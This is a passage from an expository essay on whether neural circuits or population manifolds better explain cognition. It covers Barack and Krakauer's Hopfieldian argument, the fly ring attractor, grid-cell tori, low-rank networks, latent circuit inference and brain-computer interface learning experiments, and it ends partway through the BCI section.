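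They then estimated the dimensionality of the activity. The average firing rates in each condition give a point in state space, and they defined dimensionality as the smallest number of axes needed to specify all the points. This is the embedding dimensionality of the set. Noise makes it hard to measure directly, because random variation spreads the points in every direction. They therefore estimated how many ways of sorting the conditions into two groups a linear readout could learn, testing it on trials left out of its training. If this number is $N_c$, the dimensionality is

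$$d = \log_2 N_c$$

Each extra dimension doubles the number of possible sortings. For 24 conditions the maximum is $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, and the recorded activity reached it during the delay after the second object. Simulated neurons with pure selectivity gave fewer than eight dimensions, or fewer than 256 sortings. The highest estimates required more neurons than the experiment had recorded, so Rigotti and colleagues created extra ones by relabelling the objects in the data from real neurons.

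Rigotti and colleagues analyzed errors only in the recall task, because the monkeys made too few mistakes in the other task. Across the recall task's 12 conditions, dimensionality was close to the maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Yet a decoder could identify the two objects equally well on correct and error trials, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten them. The difference in dimensionality remained when the researchers removed the linear part of each neuron's response, but became negligible when they removed the non-linear part.

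### Does the collapse explain the errors?

Barack and Krakauer say that the drop in dimensionality reflects a reduced representational capacity and helps explain the errors. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that a weaker non-linear component stops downstream neurons from reading out the correct response. However, they did not manipulate the dimensionality, so their evidence is correlational. A lapse of attention, for example, could cause both the drop and the error. Rigotti and colleagues speculate that inputs unrelated to the task disturb the population, and they argue that neurons with strong non-linear mixed selectivity are the most sensitive to this. The disturbance could then cause the drop without the drop causing the error.

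Dimensionality is also a property of the whole set of conditions. On a single trial, the population follows only one path through its state space, which cannot show how the points for 12 conditions are arranged. To explain one wrong eye movement, a neuroscientist would have to find where the state was on that trial and why the readout then failed. A better test would be to weaken only the non-linear component, leave the memory of the objects intact and see whether the same errors follow.

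*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar association in mice that had to combine two cues to choose which way to turn. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the exclusive-or of the cues on error trials than on correct ones. This makes the monkey result less likely to be a quirk of one experiment, but it is also a correlation.

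According to Barack and Krakauer, a Sherringtonian cannot use this kind of explanation, because dimensionality belongs to the population and does not reduce to individual neurons. They are right that dimensionality depends on how neurons differ from one another. If every neuron mixed the variables the same way, the population would gain only one dimension from the mixing. But the analysis also traces the drop in dimensionality to a component of each neuron's response, and a Sherringtonian can ask which connections produce that component. In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (2014), Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues found that models with fixed random connections only partly explained the mixed selectivity in prefrontal recordings. Rewiring the network with a Hebbian-inspired rule brought it closer to the data. The pattern of connections therefore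 seems to matter, although a Hopfieldian would place it at the second level of explanation.

Mixed selectivity can also arise without serving a purpose. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes simulations of a reservoir, a network with fixed recurrent connections, in which 99.9% of 1,000 neurons showed mixed selectivity. Finding such neurons in the cortex is therefore weak evidence that the animal needs them for the task.

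More dimensions aren't always better, either. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that the prefrontal cortex of monkeys comparing two numbers contained both neurons with pure selectivity and neurons with mixed selectivity. The decision about whether the numbers matched lay in a low-dimensional subspace that did not depend on which numbers they were, and it generalised to new pairs. If each pair had its own unrelated axis, what the monkey learned about one pair would not carry over to another.

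### What single nodes can represent

Barack and Krakauer also argue that circuits cannot carry the contents of thought. On their reading, only individual nodes have content in the Sherringtonian view. A person might wave for help or to say hello. The movement may be the same, but its causes differ in content, so each wave would need a distinct node with its own pathway to the muscles. The number of circuits would grow with every new reason for every movement. A single node could instead carry several contents, with one range of firing rates for "bear" and another for "briar", but Barack and Krakauer doubt that the brain could easily use such a complicated code.

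Complex contents create another problem. A single node for "snow is white" would be an extreme kind of grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. With separate nodes for "snow", "white" and the relation between them, no node represents the whole thought. Separate nodes for "dog", "bites" and "man" would also be active for both "the dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog".

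These objections depend on the premise that only single nodes carry content. But Barack and Krakauer allow that a Sherringtonian can accept population codes. If patterns of activity across nodes can carry content, 20 on-off nodes provide about a million patterns to carry it. Even if only single nodes carried content, the two waves would not need completely separate circuits, because the nodes for "help" and "hello" could connect to the same motor pathway.

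In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini proposes that the activity of single neurons makes up the representations of larger populations, including neural manifolds. In his account, the content of the whole depends largely on the contents of its parts and how they fit together, much as the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and their arrangement. He acknowledges that some manifolds may be hard to break down into parts that people can interpret. If he is right, a complex thought can exist at the level of the population while its content still depends on single neurons.

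Barack and Krakauer add that nobody has described a way to compute by quickly changing the connections between nodes, though attention in transformers arguably does this. They conclude that a Sherringtonian must leave all the computation to operations inside the nodes, which they consider too limited. Fitch (2023) replies in *Cellular computation and cognition* that each neuron is roughly as powerful as an entire artificial neural network, because its dendrites combine inputs in non-linear ways. He considers it a misconception to focus only on single cells or only on networks, and cites Barack and Krakauer as an example. He describes experiments in which stimulating one cell in a rat's cortex led to an average of only 14 spikes but changed the animal's behaviour. These experiments are good evidence that one cell can influence behaviour, but they don't establish that a cell can represent something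 as complex as "snow is white".

The Hopfieldian view faces much the same difficulty. Assigning "snow is white" to a region of state space does not explain how that region relates to the ones for "snow" and "white", or how the brain moves from that thought to "snow is cold". Barack and Krakauer's own definition requires representations to combine systematically. They acknowledge that the field still needs a theory of how neural spaces compute with representations, and that describing neural activity as a linear dynamical system is not enough.

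### Does wider coverage make a better explanation?

Barack and Krakauer's most general argument is that Hopfieldian descriptions cover every Sherringtonian system, but the reverse does not hold. In the half-centre model, for example, a Hopfieldian can give each of the two opposing groups of neurons an axis and describe their alternating activity as movement between two regions of a plane. But they say some cognitive systems may not fit a node-to-node description.

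This last claim is hard to establish for brains. A brain is made of cells that affect one another, so some diagram of nodes and connections should exist, even if it is far too large to be useful. The claim is more plausible if it means that some systems have no *useful* node-to-node description, but that would have to be shown for each system.

Even if the claim is true, a description can cover more systems simply by being less specific. One can describe a heart, a thermostat or the weather as a point moving through a state space, but this explains little about any of them. Specific claims about a space explain more. Barack and Krakauer cite a timing task in which the curvature of a neural manifold represents the animal's prior expectations about the length of an interval. This claim could turn out to be false, and most networks have no such manifold. It is explanatory because of what it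 rules out, so the argument from coverage does not support it.

Generality does help when the missing details make no difference. The window in Barack and Krakauer's example would have broken whether the ball was red or blue, so the explanation can leave out the colour. To leave out connections for the same reason, a Hopfieldian would need evidence that changing them does not alter the relevant activity and behaviour. Finding the same trajectory in a different sample of neurons would not be enough, because sampling different neurons does not change the brain's connections.

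Hopfield's network comes closer to the right test. It still worked when he kept only the sign of each connection strength, so the exact strengths mattered less than one might expect. But if he had also scrambled the signs, the network would have lost its stored memories.

### Difficulties for the Hopfieldian view

Barack and Krakauer discuss several findings that seem to favour single neurons, including grid cells, whose manifolds and circuits need closer examination, and dopamine neurons that signal the difference between expected and actual reward. They reply that a correlation with a variable does not establish a computation, which is similar to Ebitz and Hayden's warning about decoding. The same objection applies to correlations found in populations, including the one between dimensionality and errors.

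The brain's wiring is another difficulty. Specific pathways join dozens of regions, and genes may determine some of this layout. If population dynamics explain cognition, one might wonder why the wiring is so specialised. Barack and Krakauer prefer to treat the wiring as a second-level explainer. They also suggest that an explanation could include connections between populations without specifying which neuron connects to which.

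Barack and Krakauer also accept that Sherringtonian circuits matter where information enters and leaves the nervous system, such as in the sense organs and the spinal cord. A complete account of behaviour would then have to explain how these circuits interact with population activity, and they say that a theory of this interaction is still needed.

### How the two views might be related

The Hopfieldian view could replace the Sherringtonian view. Barack and Krakauer refer to Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which a field adopts a new framework after the old one cannot solve certain problems. They name exclusive-or and the diverse responses of prefrontal neurons as such problems. Since single neurons and small circuits can compute exclusive-or, the case for replacement depends more on whether circuits can explain the prefrontal responses.

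A Sherringtonian could instead try to reduce each population phenomenon to neurons and their local connections. Barack and Krakauer regard research on insect brains, where new tools make detailed circuit studies possible, as such an attempt. They doubt that it will succeed for cognition, because it would have to explain the content of thought with neurons and connections, which they consider essentially second-level explainers. But this objection assumes the Hopfieldian ranking of explainers, which a Sherringtonian rejects.

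The two views could also apply to different parts of the brain. Evolution may have produced dedicated circuits in older structures such as the brainstem, while newer, more flexible regions use population activity for many purposes. Barack and Krakauer suggest the cerebellum and basal ganglia have resisted a single explanation because researchers have applied both approaches to them. Another way to reconcile the views is to look for basic operations that neurons and populations share, such as activity that sustains itself through feedback. Barack and Krakauer think these operations would be second-level explainers at best, because explaining a cognitive ability would take a combination of them.

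Barack and Krakauer favour a new theory of computation that would cover both views. The brain might implement some computations with specific neurons and connections and others with the combined activity of a population. They think the Hopfieldian view is the best starting point for such a theory because it makes fewer assumptions about how the brain implements a computation. The resulting state spaces could include processes at every scale, from single molecules to the whole brain.

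This proposal makes it harder to apply conclusions about brains to AI. Barack and Krakauer note that it might be possible to abstract the properties of neural populations, but that other properties of brain tissue may also be important for explaining cognition. And if different brain areas need different kinds of explanation, the Hopfieldian view's success in the prefrontal cortex would be a reason to apply it to a transformer only if the transformer resembles the prefrontal cortex in the relevant ways.

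## Do circuit and manifold explanations of the brain compete?

Neuroscientists have recorded a neural manifold and mapped the wiring behind it in the fruit fly's head-direction system, which tracks the direction the fly is facing. Few other systems have manifold and circuit explanations this complete, so it is a good test of whether one excludes the other.

### The fly's compass

A heading is an angle, so it returns to its starting value after a full turn. In the fly, E-PG neurons represent heading. Their branches fill a ring-shaped structure, the ellipsoid body, and at any moment only a small group of neighbouring cells is active. This "bump" of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns. Each position of the bump corresponds to a point in state space, and a full turn takes the state around a closed loop, so the manifold is a ring with an intrinsic dimensionality of one.

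Theorists had proposed a circuit for this, the ring attractor, more than twenty years before anyone could check it. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, write the connection between cells $j$ and $k$ as

$$W_{jk} = J_I + J_E \cos(\theta_j - \theta_k)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the heading that cell $j$ prefers, $J_E$ is positive and $J_I$ is negative. If $J_E$ were 4 and $J_I$ were −2, two cells with the same preferred heading would excite each other with a weight of 2, and two with opposite headings would inhibit each other with a weight of −6. Excitation between similar cells keeps the bump going without input, and the broad inhibition stops a second bump from forming.

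The bump also has to move when the fly turns. In the model, two sets of rotation cells receive input from the head-direction cells and send it back shifted, one set clockwise and the other anticlockwise. A turn makes one set more active than the other, which pushes the bump round.

The fly's brain turned out to contain these parts. Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021), in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, used electron microscopy to map every neuron and synapse in the region that includes the ellipsoid body. According to Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, local excitation between E-PG neurons sustains the bump, and P-EN neurons act as the rotation cells. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes the offset in their connections that lets them do this.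 P-EN neurons on the left side of a second structure, the protocerebral bridge, carry signals from there to parts of the ellipsoid body shifted clockwise from the matching E-PG neurons, and those on the right side carry signals to parts shifted the other way. The real circuit also has many cell types that the model lacked, and theorists have since added them to their models.

Anatomy alone does not prove that the circuit works as an attractor. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) used light to activate cells away from the existing bump of activity on the ring while a fly flew with its head fixed. The artificial bump replaced the original one, and the circuit then maintained it. The ring cannot represent north and southwest at the same time (Simons Foundation, *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation*, 2017).

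Other experimenters tested whether the bump affects behaviour. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, brief stimulation of P-EN neurons made the bump jump to a new position while the fly walked steadily in one direction. The fly typically made a compensating turn soon afterwards, and in 40% of trials the turn returned the bump to its original position. One could predict this turn from the bump's position and the fly's goal, without knowing which cells connect to which. However, explaining why an artificial bump wipes out the original one requires knowing about the inhibitory connections.

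The exact strengths of the connections also matter far more in a small ring attractor than in Hopfield's network. An ideal ring attractor has infinitely many cells, and theorists expected a small one to have a few favoured headings towards which the bump would drift. The fly's network is small, yet Noorman and colleagues saw no such pattern when flies stood still in the dark. They showed mathematically that a network of $N$ cells can hold the bump at any heading, but only at $N - 3$ particular values of $J_E$. For six cells these are 12, 4 and 2.4. At other values the ring breaks up into separate stable points.

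### The same ring in other animals

Mice also have head-direction cells whose activity lies on a ring. But the cells are scattered over several brain regions, and nobody has found a ring-shaped layout. Some have several preferred directions, so the ring curves through many dimensions of state space but remains a closed loop. Langdon and colleagues point out that the cells need not sit in a ring for their connections to form one. They report that head-direction cells in rodents seem to lack the strong mutual excitation of the classic model. In an alternative model, structured inhibition between rotation cells and head-direction cells produces much the same ring. The manifold fits both models, so choosing between them requires measuring the connections.

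In *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) used known anatomy to model the circuits of the fruit fly and the locust, which differ in their connections. Both circuits could work as ring attractors, but the differences in wiring explained differences in performance. The fly's pattern of inhibition let its circuit respond faster to a change of heading, and extra recurrent connections made the locust's circuit more tolerant of noise.

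Grid cells have a more complicated manifold. Each cell fires at places that form a regular grid, and cells in the same module have grids with the same spacing and orientation. If the pattern repeats every 50 centimetres in one direction, a rat that walks that far returns the whole module to its starting state. The same happens along a second direction, so two circular coordinates specify the state, and the manifold is a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface.

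Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who discovered grid cells in 2005, and their collaborators found this torus in recordings from many cells (Simons Foundation, *Searching for Shapes in Neural Activity*, 2022; Langdon and colleagues). It kept its shape when the rats changed environments and when they slept. A sleeping rat is not moving through space, so its surroundings cannot be producing the pattern. This is good evidence that connections within the brain produce the torus, and it counts against models in which grid cells simply get their pattern from outside input.

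The manifold does not reveal how the cells are connected. The leading models extend the ring attractor to two dimensions, but they differ on whether cells at one edge of the network connect to cells at the opposite edge. Nobody has mapped the real wiring. Langdon and colleagues suggest testing the models by cooling the cortex or using drugs to change the strength of inhibition, because the models predict different responses in pairs of cells.

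Artificial networks suggest one reason why such wiring could be hard to recognise even with a complete map. Researchers trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back to one another, to track position from a simulated animal's movements, and some units came to behave like grid cells. The connections from any single unit looked random. When the researchers sorted the units by their tuning and averaged over many of them, they found local excitation and broad inhibition, as in the hand-built models, but spread thinly over thousands of connections.

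### A manifold derived from its wiring

A simple kind of network shows how structure spread over many connections can produce a low-dimensional manifold. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks whose connections combine a random part with a low-rank part, which reads and writes only a few directions of population activity. In the simplest case the low-rank part has rank one, and the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ is

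$$W_{ij} = \frac{m_i n_j}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of units. The vectors $m$ and $n$ each have one entry per unit. The entry $n_j$ sets how strongly the network listens to unit $j$, and $m_i$ sets how strongly the result drives unit $i$.

Leave out the random part and any outside input. If $x_i$ is the total input to unit $i$ and $\phi(x_i)$ is its firing rate, the activity changes according to

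$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + m_i\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j\,\phi(x_j)\right]$$

The bracket has the same value for every unit, so the connections can push the state only along $m$. Any activity in other directions gets no support and fades because of the term $-x_i$. What remains is a point on a line, $x_i = \kappa m_i$, where the single number $\kappa$ gives its position. Substituting this into the equation and cancelling $m_i$ leaves

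$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j\,\phi(\kappa m_j)$$

A network of any size now has one equation, and its manifold is a line.

Suppose every $m_i$ is either 1 or −1, $n = 2m$, and $\phi$ is the S-shaped function tanh, with negative values standing for firing below a baseline. Because tanh(−κ) = −tanh(κ), the two minus signs cancel for each unit with $m_j = -1$, and every unit contributes $2\tanh\kappa$ to the average:

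$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + 2\tanh\kappa$$

At $\kappa = 0.5$ the right-hand side is about 0.42, so $\kappa$ grows. At $\kappa = 3$ it is about −1.01, so $\kappa$ shrinks. The two terms balance at $\kappa \approx 1.92$ and, by symmetry, at −1.92. They also balance at zero, but any small push moves the state away from zero. The network can store a choice between two options by settling at 1.92 or −1.92. It is in effect a Hopfield network with one stored pattern, $m$, and its mirror image. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic note that a Hopfield network gains one rank-one term for each memory.

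The final equation does not depend on which units have $m_i = 1$ and which have $m_i = -1$. But these signs determine the wiring, since units with the same sign excite each other and units with opposite signs inhibit each other. The table gives four networks of four units that all obey the equation above.

| $m$ | $n$ | Wiring | Memory after silencing units 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (2, 2, −2, −2) | Units 1 and 2 against units 3 and 4 | Lost |
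| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (2, −2, 2, −2) | Units 1 and 3 against units 2 and 4 | Lost |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 2, 2) | Every unit excites every other | Lost |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (4, 4, 0, 0) | Only units 1 and 2 send signals | Kept |

Four of the six pairs of units switch between excitation and inhibition from the first network to the second, and the third network has no inhibition. The line points in different directions in state space in the three networks, so one could tell the networks apart by recording from each unit, even though $\kappa$ behaves identically in all of them.

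The fourth network is harder to distinguish from the first. It has the same $m$, so its activity lies on the same line and moves along it at the same speed. But the two networks respond differently when units 3 and 4 are silenced. In the first, silencing them halves the feedback, leaving $d\kappa/dt = -\kappa + \tanh\kappa$, and $\kappa$ decays to zero. In the fourth, it has no effect on $\kappa$, because those units contribute nothing to the feedback. Someone who had only watched the undisturbed activity could not have predicted which network would lose its memory.

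The four intact networks differ, but their wiring has the same overlap, which is the average of $m_j n_j$ and equals 2. Around $\kappa = 0$, feedback outweighs decay only if the overlap is greater than 1, so the memory would disappear with $n = 0.5m$. Changing the details of the connections does not affect the equation as long as the overlap stays the same.

When Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic strengthened the random connections, activity spread in other directions and $\kappa$ fell. Making the random part much stronger than the rest replaced the structured activity with chaos. An outside input adds a second dimension. In a simulation with 3,500 units, some became more active and others became less active or did both in turn, but the population's trajectory stayed close to a plane defined by $m$ and the input. The varied responses of single cells in the cortex could therefore have a simple underlying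 structure.

Adding rank-one terms allows more complicated manifolds. The cosine in the ring attractor's connections equals $\cos\theta_j\cos\theta_k + \sin\theta_j\sin\theta_k$, so the connections are the sum of three rank-one terms, counting the constant $J_I$. The rank sets the number of dimensions, and dividing the units into statistically distinct groups shapes the movement within them. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, showed that a network of rank $R$ with enough of these groups can approximate any $R$-dimensional dynamical system.

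Low-dimensional manifolds in the brain may not all come from low-rank wiring. Langdon and colleagues call this an open question, and a ring attractor with narrowly tuned connections can have high-rank wiring. Low-rank wiring does not guarantee low-dimensional activity either, since *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* (2025) describes weakly low-rank networks whose responses are high-dimensional.

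### Recovering a circuit from population activity

In the cases above, theorists chose the wiring and worked out the activity. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, instead inferred the wiring from the activity. They modelled the activity $y$ of a large network as $y = Qx$, where $x$ is the activity of a few nodes in a small latent circuit and each column of $Q$ is the pattern that one node produces across the whole population. They fitted $Q$ and the connections between the nodes so that the small circuit reproduces the recorded activity and also performs the task.

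They tried this on artificial networks with 50 units, trained on a task that monkeys had also done. A cue indicates whether the network should judge the colour or the motion of a stimulus. The network should choose right if the cued feature is red or rightward motion, and left if it is green or leftward motion. On many trials the two features point to opposite answers, so the network has to ignore the uncued one.

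The latent circuit had eight nodes: two for context, two for colour, two for motion and two for the choice. It accounted for 96% of the variance in the network's activity on trials not used to fit it. The motion-context node inhibited the colour nodes and the colour-context node inhibited the motion nodes, so the irrelevant feature had little influence on the choice. Older, hand-built models had the same mechanism.

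A good fit does not prove that the large network works this way. Langdon and Engel therefore compared the latent connections with the real ones, which the fitting procedure had never used. If $W$ holds the connections of the large network and $w$ those of the small circuit, theory predicts that

$$Q^T W Q = w$$

at least approximately. The two sides had a correlation of 0.89. This does not require the whole of $W$ to be low-rank, only that it contain the small circuit as a part.

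They then tested changes to the connections. Weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes should make colour interfere on motion trials. No single connection in the large network corresponds to this inhibition, so they made a small patterned change across the connection matrix, given by the product of two columns of $Q$. Colour began to affect choices on motion trials, as predicted. A second change, to the link from the red node to the right-choice node, reduced right choices on colour trials.

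They trained 200 networks in all, each from a different random starting point. The latent circuits fell into three clusters, some biased towards one side's stimuli, but all suppressed the irrelevant feature. Networks with very different individual connections can therefore share a mechanism, which one can describe as a circuit without mentioning any single unit.

The results bear on a dispute over whether the prefrontal cortex of monkeys suppresses irrelevant information. Earlier analyses of prefrontal recordings from this task had found directions in state space that tracked colour and motion. The irrelevant feature showed up along them almost as strongly as the relevant one, which seemed to rule out suppression. Langdon and Engel fitted latent circuits to the same recordings, with 727 neurons from one monkey and 574 from the other, and found directions along which the irrelevant feature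 was suppressed. When they removed the connections between the latent nodes, the suppression was much weaker, as in the earlier analyses.

Both sets of directions exist in the data, so the question is which ones the brain uses. Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to read the motion of the stimulus from an artificial network's activity. Motion was visible along the decoder's direction even when it was irrelevant. Pushing the activity in that direction hardly changed the network's choices, but an equal push along the latent circuit's motion direction did change them. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, the direction that best predicted utility also had little effect when activity was pushed along it.

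The evidence from the monkeys is weaker because nobody pushed their neural activity in either direction. Suppression was weaker on error trials, which fits the proposed mechanism but is only a correlation. The latent circuits' directions also accounted for only 11% and 7% of the total variance in the two monkeys' recordings. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted rival models equally well to prefrontal activity, so a good fit alone does not show which mechanism the brain uses.

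### Which circuits a manifold rules out

Finding a manifold can reveal something about the circuit that produced it, even if many circuits could produce the same manifold. In *Linking neural manifolds to circuit structure in recurrent networks*, Pezon, Schmutz and Gerstner (2026) used models with spiking neurons to show that circuits with different topologies can produce equivalent low-dimensional dynamics. But they also found that each circuit structure constrains those dynamics and how properties such as tuning are distributed over the neurons, so experimenters can test a proposed circuit against recordings.

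Pezon (2024), in a conference abstract with the same title, distinguishes the manifold from a "similarity space", in which each neuron's position depends on its functional properties. For head-direction cells, the position is the preferred heading. The two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions, but the symmetries of the connections link them.

A rank-two network can illustrate this. Each neuron has an entry in each of two vectors, and these two entries give its position in a plane. Let $n$ again be a multiple of $m$ for both vectors, and suppose the network has many neurons and strong enough connections. If the neurons are spread evenly round a circle, rotating the arrangement changes nothing, so the stable states form a ring. A round cloud of neurons centred on the same point has the same symmetry and also gives a ring, although the neurons fill a two-dimensional area. If the neurons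 sit in four equal clusters at the compass points, the arrangement loses this full rotational symmetry. The two coordinates then obey separate equations like the one for $\kappa$, and the network has four stable states instead of a ring.

A continuous ring of stable states would therefore rule out the four clusters but would be consistent with both the circle and the cloud. Measuring single cells could distinguish these two, because all cells on the circle are equally well tuned and differ only in their preferred direction, while the cloud includes many cells near its centre that are barely tuned. Inferring a circuit from a manifold requires these single-cell properties, which a manifold plot usually leaves out.

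### A description or a biological entity?

Langdon and colleagues argue that manifolds provide "only a descriptive model" of neural computation, and that a manifold cannot generate testable predictions without a link to causes. In *A neural manifold view of the brain*, Perich, Narain and Gallego (2025) take a manifold to describe "a meaningful biological entity", the collective states that are possible for a population of neurons given its constraints. These constraints can be intrinsic, such as connectivity, or extrinsic, such as the animal's behaviour.

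The disagreement is partly about what "manifold" means. It can mean the states a population visited during an experiment, which many circuits could have produced. Perich and colleagues mean the states the population *could* visit, so their claim goes beyond the recordings and can be wrong. The activity of a grid-cell module stays on its torus when the rat sleeps, which supports their reading in this case. If the activity had left the torus as soon as the rat fell asleep, the torus would reflect the rat's behaviour more than any limit on the cells.

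Langdon and colleagues also go too far in denying that manifolds make predictions. If we know that the bump's position represents heading, we can predict that a fly will correct its course when the bump jumps. Manifolds also predict which activity patterns an animal can quickly learn to produce, and experiments with brain-computer interfaces test this. *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* (Wärnberg and Kumar, 2019) connects this prediction to wiring by showing that patterns outside a model's manifold require much larger synaptic changes. But Langdon and colleagues are right that manifolds don't predict the effects of changing the circuit itself. The first and fourth networks in the table have the same manifold and the same movement along it, so we need to know their wiring to predict what silencing two units will do.

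Manifolds can also help researchers find circuits. Langdon and colleagues describe how researchers found a head-direction circuit in larval zebrafish because activity in part of the hindbrain formed a ring. The fish's heads were fixed in place, so the researchers could not have found the circuit's cells by measuring their tuning to head direction.

### Where the explanations compete

The two explanations often answer different questions. The ring explains what the heading systems of flies and mice have in common, and why moving the bump changes where a fly walks. The connections explain why only one bump persists and how it moves as the animal turns. A neuroscientist can accept all of these explanations.

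Circuit and manifold explanations compete when they imply different causes for the same behavior. If the prefrontal cortex suppresses irrelevant information, a decision does not depend on an unsuppressed signal, even if a decoder finds one. The two accounts cannot both be right about what drives the choice, and an experimenter could in principle test them by changing the neural activity. Langdon and colleagues also describe an extreme position that says understanding cognition at the level of circuits is unnecessary or even impossible. That position conflicts with the fly results and the latent circuits, at least for the tasks researchers have studied so far. Barack and Krakauer's view does not depend on it, since they keep neurons and synapses as second-level explainers.

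The claim that the neural space comes first is harder to test. In the rank-one network, the memory depends on the overlap of $m$ and $n$. A Sherringtonian can say that this overlap is a fact about the connections. A Hopfieldian can reply that it doesn't depend on any particular connection, and that one can rewire most of the network without affecting it. A latent circuit is just as hard to assign to one side, because its nodes are directions in state space while its links are patterns of synapses. Experiments can show that such a circuit exists and that behaviour depends on it, but which part of it counts as the first-level explainer depends on a philosophical standard for explanation.

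## What does learning with a brain-computer interface show about manifolds?

A neural manifold might only summarise what an animal did while researchers were recording. It would matter more if it also limited what the animal could learn to do. To test this, experimenters have to reward neural activity off the manifold and see whether the animal can produce it. They can do this with a brain-computer interface, which moves a cursor according to the animal's neural activity instead of its hand movements.

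### The experimenter sets the rule

When a monkey moves its arm, experimenters record only a small fraction of the neurons involved, and nobody knows exactly how each one affects the muscles. In a brain-computer interface, a program called a decoder turns the recorded activity into cursor movements. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*, a review of research on voluntary movement, points out that the decoder receives input only from the recorded neurons and completely defines how their activity maps to movement. The experimenters therefore know which patterns of activity would succeed, and they can change the mapping so that the task requires different patterns.

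Suppose an interface records two neurons that share an input, so their firing rates rise and fall together. The rates might be (10, 10), (20, 20) or (30, 30) spikes per second, so the manifold is a line in a two-dimensional state space. At first the cursor's velocity is the average of the two rates minus 20, with positive numbers meaning rightward. The experimenter could then reverse the sign of this velocity, or make the velocity half the difference between the two rates.

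| Pattern | Original mapping | Reversed mapping | Difference mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| (20, 20) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (30, 30) | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| (30, 10) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Under the reversed mapping, the monkey has to produce (10, 10) where it used to produce (30, 30). Both patterns are familiar, so the monkey only has to learn when to use them. Under the difference mapping, no familiar pattern moves the cursor. To move it right, the monkey has to produce a pattern such as (30, 10), which lies off the line. Each neuron has often fired at both rates, so only the combination is new.

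### Ten dimensions of motor cortex

In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) ran a test of this kind on two rhesus monkeys. They recorded 85 to 91 "units" a day from an array of electrodes in the arm region of each monkey's primary motor cortex. A unit was all the spikes detected on one electrode, so it could include spikes from more than one neuron. The monkey had 7.5 seconds to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight surrounding targets, and it got juice when it succeeded.

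Each day began with a calibration, from which Sadtler and colleagues estimated the manifold by factor analysis. This method resembles principal component analysis, but it separates the variation that units share from the variation private to each unit. It models the activity as

$$u = \Lambda z + \mu + \varepsilon$$

where $u$ has one entry per unit, $z$ contains ten factors, $\mu$ is the average activity and $\varepsilon$ is private noise. Each column of $\Lambda$ is the pattern that one factor produces across the units. The manifold consists of the patterns that combinations of these columns can make, so it is a flat ten-dimensional subspace. The best number of factors ranged from 4 to 16 and averaged just under ten. Sadtler and colleagues make no claim about the "true" dimensionality of motor cortex, which probably depends on what the animal is doing.

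Their decoder first estimated the factors and then turned them into a velocity. Leaving out the smoothing over time, one can write this as $v = KLu$, where $L$ estimates the ten factors and $K$ turns them into horizontal and vertical velocity. After a few hundred trials, Sadtler and colleagues inserted a shuffle, $P$, in one of two places:

$$v = K\,P\,L\,u \quad \text{(within the manifold)} \qquad\qquad v = K\,L\,P\,u \quad \text{(outside the manifold)}$$

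A within-manifold change shuffled the factors, so familiar patterns still controlled the cursor but moved it in new ways. An outside-manifold change shuffled the units before the decoder estimated the factors, so good control required combinations of activity that the units did not normally produce. Unlike the difference mapping above, these mappings still let familiar activity move the cursor, though badly.

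The monkeys had 400 or 600 trials to adapt, with no cue about which kind of change they faced. They generally regained good control of the cursor in the 42 within-manifold sessions, but their performance mostly stayed impaired in the 54 outside-manifold sessions, although they learned a few of those mappings. When the original mapping returned, one monkey had more trouble readjusting after within-manifold sessions than after outside-manifold ones, which suggests that it had learned more in them. The other monkey showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant. Neither monkey got better at learning new mappings during the study.

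The outside-manifold mappings could have been harder to learn for some other reason, so Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of change on how much they initially disrupted control and on the angle between the old and new mappings. For one monkey, there were far more possible outside-manifold changes than within-manifold ones, which might have made the right activity harder to find. For the other monkey, the researchers made the numbers equal, at 3,628,800 each, and the difference in learning remained.

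They also calculated how far each unit's preferred direction, the direction of cursor movement for which it fires most, would have to turn. On average, the two kinds of change required similar turns. Within each kind, the size of the turn did not predict how much either monkey learned. Studying the units one at a time would therefore not have shown why some mappings were hard to learn.

### Reusing old patterns and making new ones

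A monkey may be unable to produce a pattern even if it lies on the manifold. Suppose the experimenter halves the effect of the two neurons, so that the velocity is a quarter of their summed rates, minus 10. Moving right at 10 now takes (40, 40), which is on the line but beyond the range the neurons have used. The best strategy would be to extend the activity to that point. A monkey that could only assign its old patterns to new movements would stop at (30, 30), which now gives a velocity of 5.

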